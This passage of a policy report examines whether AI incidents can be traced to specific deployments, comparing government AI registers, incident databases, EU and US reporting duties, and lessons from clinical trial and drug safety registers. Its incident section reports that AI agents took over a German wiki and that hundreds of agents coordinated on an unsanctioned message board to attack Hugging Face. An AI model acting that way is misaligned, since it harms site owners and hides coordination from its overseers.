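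The researchers mainly object that the entries describe the technology in detail but hardly describe the people who use it. The entries rarely explain how staff learn to interpret a system's output, or what an officer does when the system is wrong. Das and colleagues fear that such registers will create an appearance of accountability without much substance. The omission also makes incidents harder to trace. If an immigration officer rejects an application after reading an AI summary, an investigator must find out whether the summary was mistaken or the officer misread it, and needs to know how the officer was supposed to use the summary.

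The register also shows how AI spreads inside a government. The broadcasting and telecommunications regulator built a chatbot called CANChat, and several other bodies then adopted or adapted it, including the national library and the department for Indigenous services. The regulator is therefore a provider to other government bodies, even though it doesn't sell the software. If it found a fault in CANChat, it would need to know which bodies had copied the software and what they had changed.

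### Tracing with the registers

The table compares the British, American and Canadian registers on the points that matter most for tracing.

| | Britain | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of entry | One tool | One use; everyday commercial uses by category | One system |
| Entries | 155 | About 3,600 | 409 |
| Status | From pre-deployment to retired | Pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired | In development, in production and others |
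| Version | Yes, for each model | No | No |
| Identifier | A number for each record in the 2021 template | Required, but agencies may remove it from public copies | Yes |
| Supplier | Name, identification number and role | Name, often missing | Name |
| Updating | Review recommended every few months | Yearly, with more frequent updates encouraged | First edition in November 2025 |
| Left out | Most internal tools; police and councils need not file | Defence, intelligence and most basic research | More than 150 organisations have no entry |

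None of the three is a full deployment register. The American inventory comes closest for the uses that agencies report individually, because it defines each entry by the AI's purpose. A British department could describe two uses of one tool in a single record.

Backward tracing is most practical in Britain. Suppose a department's software starts to misread letters from benefit claimants after an update. A claimant who knew which department had made the decision could look up the system's record to find the supplier and model version, then check the archive for the version in use at the time. This would work only if the department had filed a record and kept it up to date. An American claimant could learn the system's purpose, when the agency began using it and perhaps the vendor's name, but would have to ask the agency for the version.

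The American register's entry for the Mobile Fortify app lists Immigration and Customs Enforcement as the user and 20 May 2025 as the starting date. According to the entry, the app sends faces and fingerprints to matching systems at another agency, Customs and Border Protection, and the immigration agency neither owns nor tests those models. Someone the app misidentified would therefore know to complain to both agencies, which is more than most victims of a faulty system could find out. They would still need the agencies' logs to prove that an officer had used the app on them, because no public register records individual cases.

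Forward tracing is harder everywhere. A British official looking for every tool that uses version 4.1 of a model could not filter the repository by version or supplier, only by fields such as organisation, region and status. The repository has only 155 records, so the official could read them all in a few days, but would miss internal tools and any department whose record was out of date. The official could use the resulting list to start warning people, but not to prove that everyone had been warned.

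The American inventory is too long to read in this way, but agencies must publish it as a searchable spreadsheet. A search for a vendor's name would miss the many entries that list no supplier, and would not distinguish between the vendor's products unless the agency had named them. In Canada, a search for Microsoft would return 46 systems. Someone would then have to ask each organisation which Microsoft product and version it uses, and would still know nothing about organisations with no entry.

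## Can AI incident reports be traced to a deployment?

Government registers are organized by system, but an investigator usually has to start from an incident. Journalists and volunteers have produced most of the public records of AI incidents so far. The EU and California now require some AI companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027.

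### Records built from news stories

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit an incident, usually with a link to a news story, and editors decide whether to add it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically searches the news for AI incidents.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two projects define an incident differently. The database includes near misses, while the OECD's definition requires actual harm. If a chatbot recommended a fatal dose and a nurse noticed in time, the database could list the case as an incident, but the OECD would call it a hazard.

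Reporting to either project is voluntary and has no deadline. Entries in the AI Incident Database name the alleged developer and deployer where the editors can identify them. Both projects depend on what journalists could find out about the software version and the site of use. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), in *Message Incoming*, think the two collections contain only a small fraction of all incidents. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, say that AI companies could fill many of the gaps but have shown little interest, and that most of the database's top contributors come from civil society.

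News-based records also over-represent famous products. More people want to read about ChatGPT than about an obscure benefits calculator. Users can screenshot a chatbot's bad answer, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that software ranked them. Journalists also tend to name the brand the public sees, which may not belong to the company whose model caused the problem.

A count of incidents is therefore a poor guide to risk. Suppose a chatbot has 50 recorded incidents from a billion conversations, and a hospital triage tool has five from 10,000 patients. The chatbot has ten times as many incidents, but the triage tool's recorded rate is 10,000 times higher. Comparing the two requires a *denominator*, the amount each system was used, and news stories rarely give it.

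It is also unclear what counts as one incident, which Sidhu and colleagues list among the field's unsolved problems. If a faulty update makes a hiring tool reject 10,000 qualified people at 400 employers, an editor could record one incident, 400 or 10,000. To count by deployment, the editor would first have to find out which employers had installed the update.

### A study of 480 incidents

In May 2026, *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* used the AI Incident Database to examine whether incidents leave any public sign of the monitoring and reporting that regulators expect. The researchers started with 1,365 records, kept those from 2020 to 2026, and removed deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams, copyright disputes and other cases they considered less relevant. This left 480 incidents.

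The researchers coded the incidents automatically, using keywords in the news reports and information already in the database. They compared each incident with nine provisions from the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) and a voluntary American framework for managing AI risk. For Article 73 of the AI Act, which requires companies to report serious incidents, the software looked for a sign that the incident was severe and for evidence that someone had formally reported it. It found no evidence of a report for 82.9% of the incidents the researchers thought Article 73 would cover.

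The result suggests that someone relying on public sources would find signs of an official report for only about one serious incident in six. It does not mean that companies broke the law in the other 82.9% of cases, because Article 73 did not yet apply when these incidents happened and the database covers the whole world. A company may also have told a regulator in confidence, and a journalist would probably not have known. The researchers accept that missing evidence can reflect a gap in the public record instead of a failure by the company. They have also not yet compared their software's coding with experts' judgement.

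Evidence of a data-protection impact assessment was even rarer, appearing in only 0.4% of the incidents. In these assessments, an organisation describes how it will use people's data and what could go wrong, so an investigator could often learn from one what the deployer was using the system for. The GDPR applied to 219 of the incidents, and for 92.2% of those the researchers could not tell whether anyone had complied.

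The researchers put most weight on comparing incidents that organisations detected through their own monitoring with those that outsiders discovered. Organisations detected only 24 of the 480 incidents themselves. Of those, 87.5% at least partly met the AI Act's monitoring requirement, compared with 5.3% of the rest. However, the comparison is partly circular, because the software used the way an incident was detected as evidence of whether the organisation was monitoring its system, so an organisation that found its own incident was very likely to pass.

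The study also does not establish how many incidents are traceable, because the researchers recorded details such as sector, country and date but not whether a record identified the software version. They found signs of a recall, suspension or shutdown in 57.5% of the incidents, mostly after outside pressure. A news story about a shutdown may cover one deployer while others continue to run the same software.

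### Compulsory reports

Companies know much more about their systems than journalists do, so reports that companies must file could be far easier to trace to a deployment. The table compares the four main reporting duties as of December 2026.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU AI Act, Article 55 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Formally in force, but probably covers no system until December 2027 | In force since August 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
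| Who must report | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
| Trigger | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | The same | Mainly catastrophic harm, or death or injury after theft of a model or loss of control over it | The same as California |
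| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Product | Yes | The Act lists no fields | No | No |
| Version | Yes | The Act lists no fields | No | No |
| Deployer | Only if the deployer files the report | The Act lists no fields | No | No |
| Site of use | Country only | The Act lists no fields | No | No |

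The status of Article 73 is disputed for the same reason as the duty to register, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk but not the reporting duty. For AI in regulated products such as lifts, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays those rules until August 2028. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus* lists the reporting duty as applying to AI in regulated products since August 2026. A lift manufacturer could reply that its system is not legally high-risk until 2028, and the wording of the regulation seems to support that reading.

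The Digital Omnibus also changed who receives some of these reports. Providers normally report to the authority in the country where the incident happened. But a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will usually report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The AI Office must then inform the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If such a system from a company based in Ireland injured someone in Poland, the AI Office would have to inform the Irish authority. The new rule does not require it to inform the Polish authority, which would be better placed to visit the site.

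Article 55 covers models instead of high-risk systems. Their providers must give the AI Office "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures", according to the Act's text as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Act does not define "relevant information", but the Commission has published a separate template for these reports.

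The two American laws deal with disasters. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. California developers must also report a model that uses deception against them to escape the developer's controls, when this materially increases catastrophic risk, even if no harm results. Neither law would require anyone to report a hiring tool that rejected thousands of older applicants. In the EU the same failure could count as a serious incident, because it might breach laws against discrimination.

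California's statute, as published by Counsel Stack, requires a report to contain only four things: the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. New York's law has the same list, according to IRMI, a publisher of guidance on insurance and risk. A developer may identify the model and the customer in its description, but neither law requires it.

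Members of the public can also file reports in both states, but will probably learn little from reports filed by others. California must begin publishing anonymised yearly summaries by January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. A reader might learn that a model had contributed to a death, but not which model.

New York could still add the model version and the deployer to its reporting form without a new law. The final RAISE Act, which the governor signed in March 2026, lets a new office in the state's financial regulator make rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the office may consider additional reporting requirements. Developers may not always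 know these details, though. The governor's earlier signing memo, which appears in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), would let a developer describe the limits of its knowledge when an unaffiliated company has modified its model.

### The European form

The most detailed official form is the European Commission's draft for Article 73, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025). It has fields for the system's EU database number, name, model, serial number and software version. An authority with a completed form would know exactly which product had failed.

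An incident report might not show where the AI system was deployed. The form has fields for the provider's name and address, but the person completing it describes the operator at the time of the incident by ticking "Professional user" or "Other". The deployer's name appears if the deployer files the report, and perhaps if one of its employees was the first to raise the alarm. The form has no field for the hospital, office or factory where the incident took place. The EU database number would not supply the missing details, because the database will not list private deployers.

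The draft seems to be based on a form for physical goods, since it has a field for the batch number and another that calls the provider the "manufacturer". A machine's serial number may be enough to find its owner through sales records. But thousands of customers can use the same copy of an online AI service, so a serial number may not exist or may not distinguish between them.

Some of the questions are also hard to answer consistently. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the end date of an incident could mean the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. An investigator needs the right dates to work out which version was running. The form also has a field for the number of users affected, but the people AI harms are often not its users, such as job applicants harmed when a recruiter's hiring tool fails.

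### Tracing one incident

In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and filled it with their own messages. OpenAI reported the incident to the European Commission, which confirmed on 7 September that it had the report and was examining it (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*).

If the wiki's owner had wanted to trace the messages, the site's edit history would probably have shown account names or network addresses, which might not have led to OpenAI. The company's own report and the publicity around it identified it as the provider. OpenAI was apparently also the deployer, since the agents were its own.

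People outside the Commission and the company could learn nothing more from official sources. According to Hennis, the Commission's confirmation did not include the model's name or version, or the task the agents had been working on. The Commission also would not say when the report had arrived or which article of the Act it came under. Reuters had reported that OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki for weeks before they said anything in public, but without the filing date an outsider could not tell whether they had informed the authorities promptly. The report may contain all of this information, but it is confidential.

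A less cautious company might not have reported the incident to the Commission. Hennis doubts that the Act required a report, because nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and no published account pointed to a breach of fundamental rights. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The code also requires companies to consider near misses when they reassess their risks, so they must track more incidents than they have to report.

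Investigators got much further with the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026), says that OpenAI disclosed the attack both publicly and to the AI Office. It concludes that the Act required a report in this case, but warns that it may not in similar cases in future. An investigation published in August by METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR could reconstruct the attack in such detail partly because a single company had both developed and run the agents.

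Most deployments involve more than one company. A hospital might buy a triage tool from a software firm that built it on another company's model. After an injury, the hospital could name the tool, the software firm could name the model, and only the model's developer might know that it had changed the model the week before. Tracing the injury would also require each company to have kept its logs. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, but a patient may take longer than that to suspect that software was involved.

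Model developers have published little about how they would trace a problem through other companies' products. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the safety policies of eleven AI developers and found explicit measures for this in only two, Microsoft's and NVIDIA's. NVIDIA watermarks its models' output so that people can identify where it came from, and Microsoft offers its customers monitoring tools. Neither is a list of who runs which version of a model. The review covered only public documents, so some companies may have better unpublished measures.

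### Designing reports that investigators can trace

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals. They found that few systems both help people learn from mistakes and hold companies responsible for them. A company that expects a fine has a reason to disclose as little as possible, so a voluntary system will receive few reports if they go straight to the body that issues the fines. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need separate systems for the two purposes. The EU has tried to reduce the conflict within a single system by stating in its code of practice that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing".

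Another choice is which incidents companies must report. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues recommend starting with compulsory reports for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reports for the rest, because vague or broad duties could swamp the authorities with poor information. This would keep the workload manageable, but reporting would be voluntary for most cases like the faulty hiring tool. A small error repeated across 400 employers may do more damage than one severe failure, yet each employer may think its share is too minor to report.

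Croxton and colleagues want forms to require as little as possible, so that companies are not discouraged from reporting. Sidhu and colleagues propose a longer template, in which the model's name and version are compulsory. Both aims can be met if the company files a short report first and adds technical detail later, as the longer template allows. The first report could include the version number, which a provider should be able to look up in minutes, even though finding the cause of a failure may take months.

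Even the longer template has no separate field for the organisation using the system or the place where it was used. It has fields for the reporter's affiliation and role, so a report from a deployer would identify the deployer, but a report from the provider might not. A provider could name its customer in the optional description of how the system was being used.

Several people may need to report the same incident, because each knows a different part of it. Wei and Heim give the example of American aviation, where at least ten other sources supplement the main system for reporting collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Air traffic staff provided 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that also came from other sources. For an AI incident, the provider could identify the version of the system, the deployer could explain how its staff used the output, and the injured person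 could describe the harm.

An authority could combine these reports only if it knew they concerned the same deployment. Patients rarely know a model's version number, but they usually know which hospital treated them and when. If a register listed the hospital's deployments and kept old entries, the authority could use the hospital's name and the treatment date to find the model's version and provider.

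## What did compulsory clinical trial registration achieve, and where did it fail?

A hospital usually has to publicly register a trial of a new drug, but it rarely has to do the same when it starts using an AI tool. Clinical trials have had a large public register for more than twenty years, and researchers have spent much of that time checking how well the organisations behind the trials comply with the registration rules.

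The register was partly a response to missing results. If a company runs five trials of a drug and publishes only the two that went well, a doctor who reads everything in print will overrate the drug and will not know about the other three. *Issues in the registration of clinical trials* (Zarin, Ide and colleagues, 2007) traces the growing interest in trial registers to public concern about incomplete and late results.

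The largest register is ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US National Library of Medicine opened in 2000. Each trial has a *sponsor*, the organisation or person that starts and controls it. If US law covers the trial, the sponsor must normally register it within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post a summary of the results within a year of the *primary completion date*. This is the day when researchers take the last measurement they need for the trial's main outcome. Sponsors registered trials much more readily than they posted results.

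### How journals made registration normal

Registration became common before US law required it for most trials. *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* describes the rule that the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which includes the leading journals, applied from 2005. Its members would publish a trial only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling participants. Researchers with trials already under way had until September of that year to register them.

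The registry's staff counted 13,153 registered studies in May 2005 and 22,714 in October, a rise of 73%. The registry had already been open for five years, so its existence alone cannot explain the jump. By spring 2007 it held 36,249 trials from about 140 countries, according to Zarin and colleagues. It has since passed 500,000 studies, but by then laws and research funders were also requiring registration.

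The rule worked largely because researchers had to act before they knew their results. Anyone who hoped to publish a success had to register the trial at the start, and if the drug then failed, the entry was already public. The rule was also easy to enforce, because an editor could look up a registration number in minutes and a researcher who could not publish might have wasted years of work. An AI buyer that refused to pay for unregistered systems would have similar power over vendors.

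Not every editor applied the rule. *Surgical trials and trial registers* (2013) examined 103 randomised trials in journals whose instructions required registration. Eighteen had never been registered, and another 45 were registered only after the trial began. Many of these trials were too recent for their researchers to say the rule was new to them. Of the 86 that began recruiting in 2006 or later, 15 were unregistered and 33 were registered late. A researcher who waits to register may see some of the data first, and can then leave a failing trial out of the register or change what it was supposed to measure.

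On-time registration later became more common, at least in California. In *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, Malički, Nachev and colleagues (2025) studied 1,091 registered trials that reached primary completion between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had registered 64% of these trials by the month the trial started. This share rose from 52% for trials that reached primary completion in 2014 to 71% later in the period.

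### Results under the 2007 law

In 2007, Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which required sponsors to post results as well as register their trials. The law covers trials with a link to the United States that test drugs, biological products or medical devices, except for the earliest safety and feasibility studies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces it. The law appears to cover fewer than 15% of the registered studies that began between January 2017 and January 2023 (Califf, Cutler and colleagues, 2025, *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*).

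Trial results reached the registry slowly. *The ClinicalTrials.gov results database* (Zarin, Tse and colleagues, 2011) reported that in September 2010 the registry was receiving about 330 new registrations a week but only 30 new sets of results. Some gap was natural because trials can take years, but sponsors and researchers also disagreed about which trials the law covered. The government settled most of these questions in detailed rules that took effect in January 2017, almost a decade after the law.

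The first trials under the new rules had to report in January 2018. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, downloaded the whole registry in September 2019 and found 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 40.9% of these trials, and 63.8% had results by then. The median time to submit results was 424 days, 59 more than the law allows.

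More recent counts show a larger share of trials with results, but they cover different sets of trials.

| Count | Trials due to report | Results on time | Results at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeVito and colleagues, September 2019 | 4,209 | 40.9% | 63.8% |
| Oxford's TrialsTracker, April 2025 | 25,691 | Not given | 78% |
| FDA, 2026 | Not disclosed | Not given | 70.4% |

The Oxford team built a website, the TrialsTracker, to count overdue trials. Malički and colleagues quote its figure of 78% as the share of trials that reported within a year, but it seems to include late results. The FDA calculated that 29.6% of the trials highly likely to fall under the law had no results, so 70.4% had some. The law firm King & Spalding points out that the FDA did not disclose which years it had examined. The FDA may have included older trials that the tracker leaves out.

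Part of the improvement since 2019 may have come from sponsors having more time to report. In the Lancet study, no trial's results had been due for more than about 20 months, so slow sponsors had little chance to catch up. By 2025, some had had seven years. The share of trials with results could therefore rise from 64% to 78% even if sponsors were no more punctual than before.

A study of brain cancer trials has a similar problem. In *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials*, Kendall, Rechberger and colleagues (2025) found that only 13% of 255 trials had posted results within 12 months. The share reporting within five years rose from 74% before 2017 to 95% afterwards, which they credit to the new rules. However, they studied only trials that had posted results by May 2024. Any trial that finished after May 2019 had to have reported within five years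 to be included, so the share was bound to be high for recent trials. The rules may have helped, but this comparison is weak evidence that they did.

### About ten notices and no known fines

The FDA enforces the law in steps. On 17 March 2026, it signed a letter called a *pre-notice of noncompliance* to Duchesnay, a Canadian drug company that had tested a nausea drug on pregnant adolescents. FDA staff could see that the company had entered results into the registry's system in 2022 but had never completed the submission. The agency gave the company 30 days to respond. According to the letter, if a sponsor does nothing, the FDA can send a formal notice of noncompliance, and 30 days after that it can seek fines of up to $10,000 a day, adjusted for inflation.

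The FDA has rarely gone beyond pre-notices. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) counts 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. In 2020, DeVito and colleagues reported no public record of any enforcement under the 2017 rules and estimated that strict enforcement could already have brought in more than $4 billion in fines. McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* reports that the agency had never imposed a fine, and the penalty column in the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov - Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* was still empty in July 2026.

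On 30 March 2026, the FDA tried a gentler approach on a much larger scale. It messaged more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results or had not passed the registry's quality checks, and asked them to comply voluntarily. The agency does not appear to have published how many recipients then posted results.

In October the FDA sent formal notices to Duchesnay and another company, Addex Pharma (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). These bring the total to ten, assuming the agency sent no others after the July count. The FDA had sent Duchesnay's pre-notice two weeks before the March messages, so those messages did not start the case. The formal notice came about seven months after the pre-notice, which had set a 30-day limit.

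The few notices the FDA sends may work well. Califf and colleagues, several of them FDA officials, call the sequence of letters "very effective" for the trials that receive them. The FDA's table offers some support, listing response letters in six of the first eight cases, three to ten months after the notice. But the agency is judging its own work, and it chooses which sponsors to pursue. Even if every letter succeeded, 232 pre-notices in 13 years would be few compared with the roughly 5,650 trials that had no results on Oxford's tracker in April 2025.

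Officials have defended this restraint by saying that they have limited resources and must establish that the law covers a trial before they act. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a student-led group, petitioned the FDA to enforce the law more strictly and to publish the pre-notices it had kept private. The agency agreed to publish them but refused the request for fines, citing its discretion, as Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* explains.

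More fines might not fix every cause of missing results. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". Wicks and Clissold, lawyers in this field, think deliberate concealment is less common than missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who should file. Some sponsors no longer exist. *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) cites two other lawyers who said researchers tend to focus on journal publication and may not know about the separate duty to post results. A reminder may be enough for researchers who forgot, though companies hiding a failed drug may need the threat of a fine.

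Sponsors seem to do better when the regulator orders a particular study. *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (RAPS, 2026) describes research on the follow-up studies that the FDA assigns when it approves a drug. Companies completed them for nearly nine in ten drugs and made most of the results public. These companies were still selling the drugs and dealing with the FDA, whereas a sponsor whose product has failed may have no further business with the agency. The figures are for drugs rather than individual trials, so they can't be compared directly with the reporting rates above.

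### How early registration exposes later silence

Registration helped outsiders even when the FDA did not act, because they knew which results to expect. Suppose a sponsor registers a trial with a primary completion date of 1 June 2025 and has no permission to delay its results. The results are due by 1 June 2026. From 2 June, anyone can see that they are missing, work out how late they are and name the sponsor, without needing a leak from an employee. Missing reports of drug side effects are harder to spot, because a hospital that files no reports may have seen no side effects.

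Oxford's tracker automates this calculation. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* explains that the FDA was not publicly tracking compliance, so the institute does. The site takes data from the registry and sorts trials into ongoing, reported, reported late and overdue. It lists each overdue trial with its sponsor and the number of days it is overdue, and ranks the sponsors. It was still being updated weekly in November 2026.

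The 2017 rules made this count much more reliable by adding the data fields that show whether the law covers a trial. Earlier researchers had to guess, and DeVito and colleagues say that two well-known studies wrongly included trials that did not have to report. The law also requires sponsors to keep their entries accurate, so a sponsor that appears overdue only because it never corrected a date is still in breach. If it does change the date, the registry's public history shows the old one.

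Whether the law covers a trial sometimes depends on whether the trial is part of certain applications to the FDA, which is confidential. In those cases, the Oxford team leaves the trial out to avoid wrongly accusing a sponsor, so the tracker probably undercounts overdue trials. In 2020, a federal court extended the duty to many trials from before 2017, but *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that the tracker did not yet include them.

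The registry also shows which trials lack results, even when no law requires them. In October 2020, thirty British universities had 1,468 trials without results on ClinicalTrials.gov at least 13 months after primary completion, and the US law applied to only four of them. Among the California trials, 19% had produced no results in any form, including conference posters, within five years. Only 8% of the California trials were legally required to report results, so the FDA could do nothing about the others, though patients who volunteered for them may feel just as let down.

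There is less evidence that tracking late reporting reduces it. The Oxford team made its method public in February 2018, yet the share of trials reporting on time stayed flat from July 2018 until September 2019. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) describes a campaign that used the tracker's data to press 39 sponsors with poor records. Their compliance rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026, although some sponsors' compliance fell. UAEM reports no comparison group, so some of this small rise might have happened without the campaign.

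### Trials that nobody registers

All these counts include only registered trials. If a sponsor runs ten trials, registers them all and reports eight, the tracker will list two as overdue, but if it registers only the eight it later reports, its record will look perfect. Failing to register a trial that the law covers is also illegal, but someone has to discover the trial before the law can be enforced.

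The surgical study found 18 unregistered trials by starting from published papers and then searching the registers. This method misses unpublished trials, and trials with disappointing results are more likely to go unpublished. To find a trial that was neither published nor registered, researchers would need an independent record, such as an ethics committee's approval.

### Companies and universities

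Drug companies comply more often than universities, despite having a worse reputation for hiding results. In the Lancet study, the odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other non-government sponsors, after adjustment for differences between their trials. The US government's trials had the lowest rate, with 31.4% reported on time. However, once a trial was overdue, it was more likely to stay unreported if a company sponsored it. That pattern would fit a mixture of efficient companies and a smaller group that never intended to report, although the data do not show motives.

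A sponsor's experience mattered even more than whether it was a company. The odds of reporting at all were 17 times as high for the sponsors with the most registered trials as for those with the fewest. Tidmarsh, in *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, suggests that large companies benefit from having departments that deal with regulators. At a university, the duty may fall on a professor who runs one trial every few years and has no assistant. The FDA and its research partners have recommended that universities set up central offices for this work. Among AI deployers, a large bank with compliance staff may similarly be more likely to file on time than a small clinic.

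### What AI deployments lack

A trial register can reveal missing results because they are due a year after a known date. Most AI deployments have no such deadline. A hospital may use a triage tool for eight years, and a register entry last updated in the first year could describe a system that is stable, heavily modified or long since switched off.

The US government's AI inventory comes closest, since the gap should be visible when a use drops off the yearly list without a final entry. But missing identifiers, which also hampered Brookings, make such gaps hard to confirm. ClinicalTrials.gov gives each trial a permanent number, so a researcher can follow it even if its title changes.

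Each trial also has a single lead sponsor that is legally responsible for its entry, however many hospitals take part. When several organisations are involved in an AI tool, each could reasonably expect another to register it. Most medical researchers also want to publish, which gave journal editors power over them, but an employer that screens job applicants with AI has no comparable reason to make its use public.

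## How much harm is missing from drug and device safety databases?

When nobody reports a side effect, nothing shows that a report is missing, unlike when a trial result is overdue. Regulators have collected reports of side effects since the 1960s, and researchers have spent decades trying to estimate how many side effects go unreported.

Drug and device safety databases depend mainly on *spontaneous reporting*, in which someone notices a problem with a drug or device in ordinary use and tells the manufacturer or a regulator. An *adverse event* is any harm that follows treatment, whatever its cause. An *adverse drug reaction* is harm that the drug caused or that someone suspects it caused.

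### From a patient to a national database

Suppose a British patient's skin turns yellow two weeks after she starts a new painkiller. She or her doctor can send a report to the Yellow Card scheme, which the national medicines regulator runs. The report needs an identifiable patient, a reporter, a suspected drug and a reaction. Staff give the reaction a standard medical term, such as "jaundice", so that a computer can group it with similar cases. If she complains to the manufacturer instead, the company must pass a serious case on to the regulator.

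The American and European systems work in much the same way.

| System | Who runs it | Who must report | Who may report |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), United States | The FDA | Drug companies, within 15 days if a reaction is serious and unexpected | Health professionals and patients |
| EudraVigilance, European Union | The European Medicines Agency | Drug companies and national authorities, within 15 days if a reaction is serious | Health professionals and patients, through a company or national authority |
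| Yellow Card, United Kingdom | The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | Drug companies, within 15 days if a reaction is serious | Health professionals and patients |

Doctors also have a duty to report in some countries. Swedish rules from 2006 required doctors, dentists and nurses to report serious reactions, as well as most reactions to drugs that had been on the market for two years or less. Elsewhere, companies have the strictest duties, but they often learn of a reaction only if a doctor or patient contacts them.

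In March 2026 the FDA merged several of its databases into the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which replaced FAERS and also displays reports about vaccines, cosmetics and animal food. The agency used to process about 6 million reports a year in seven databases, according to its announcement, and it now publishes new reports in real time instead of quarterly. It planned to add its medical device database, MAUDE, by the end of May. In June, Chen (2026) wrote in *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)*, a guide for device companies, that the move had taken place. Investigators now have fewer websites to search, but events that nobody reported are still missing.

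### How many reactions go unreported

To measure underreporting, researchers need a fuller count of reactions than the regulator has. In England, for example, researchers used prescription records to find every patient who had received certain new drugs, then sent the patients' doctors questionnaires asking what had happened and which reactions they had reported to the regulator. Suspected reactions that the doctors described but had not reported counted as missing.

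*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviews 37 studies from 12 countries that compared spontaneous reports with a more intensive search for reactions. The median underreporting rate was 94%, so in a typical study the regulator had received about six reports for every 100 reactions the researchers found. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

Estimates of the true number of reactions vary widely across that range. If 94% of reactions are missing, 100 reports represent about 1,700 reactions. At 82% they represent about 560, and at 98% they represent 5,000. Anyone who scaled up from the median could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

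The evidence is mixed on whether doctors report serious reactions more reliably than other reactions. In five studies of general practice, the median share that went unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, however, the median for serious reactions was 95%. Another 19 studies each looked for a particular serious reaction to a particular drug, and their median was 85%.

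The 94% figure has several weaknesses. The studies used very different methods, and a median gives small studies the same weight as large ones. Intensive searches can miss reactions, in which case the true gap is wider, but they can also pick up mild and familiar reactions, such as an upset stomach from an antibiotic, that would tell a regulator little. The review is also twenty years old. Hazell and Shakir called for research into whether online forms and direct reporting by patients would help, and both have since become common.

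Other estimates vary even more. The review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which large areas of skin die and peel away. Hospitals treated 674 cases in six years, but the national monitoring programme received reports of only 4%. At one Australian centre, by contrast, staff reported 71.6% of 81 cases of severe skin reactions to drugs. In a group of 80 patients with anaphylaxis, a dangerous allergic reaction, the share was 47.5%. All of these conditions are hard to overlook, so severity alone does not explain the differences. A regulator could not safely assume any one rate of underreporting for a new drug, and assuming one for an AI system would be even less safe.

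### Why professionals do not report

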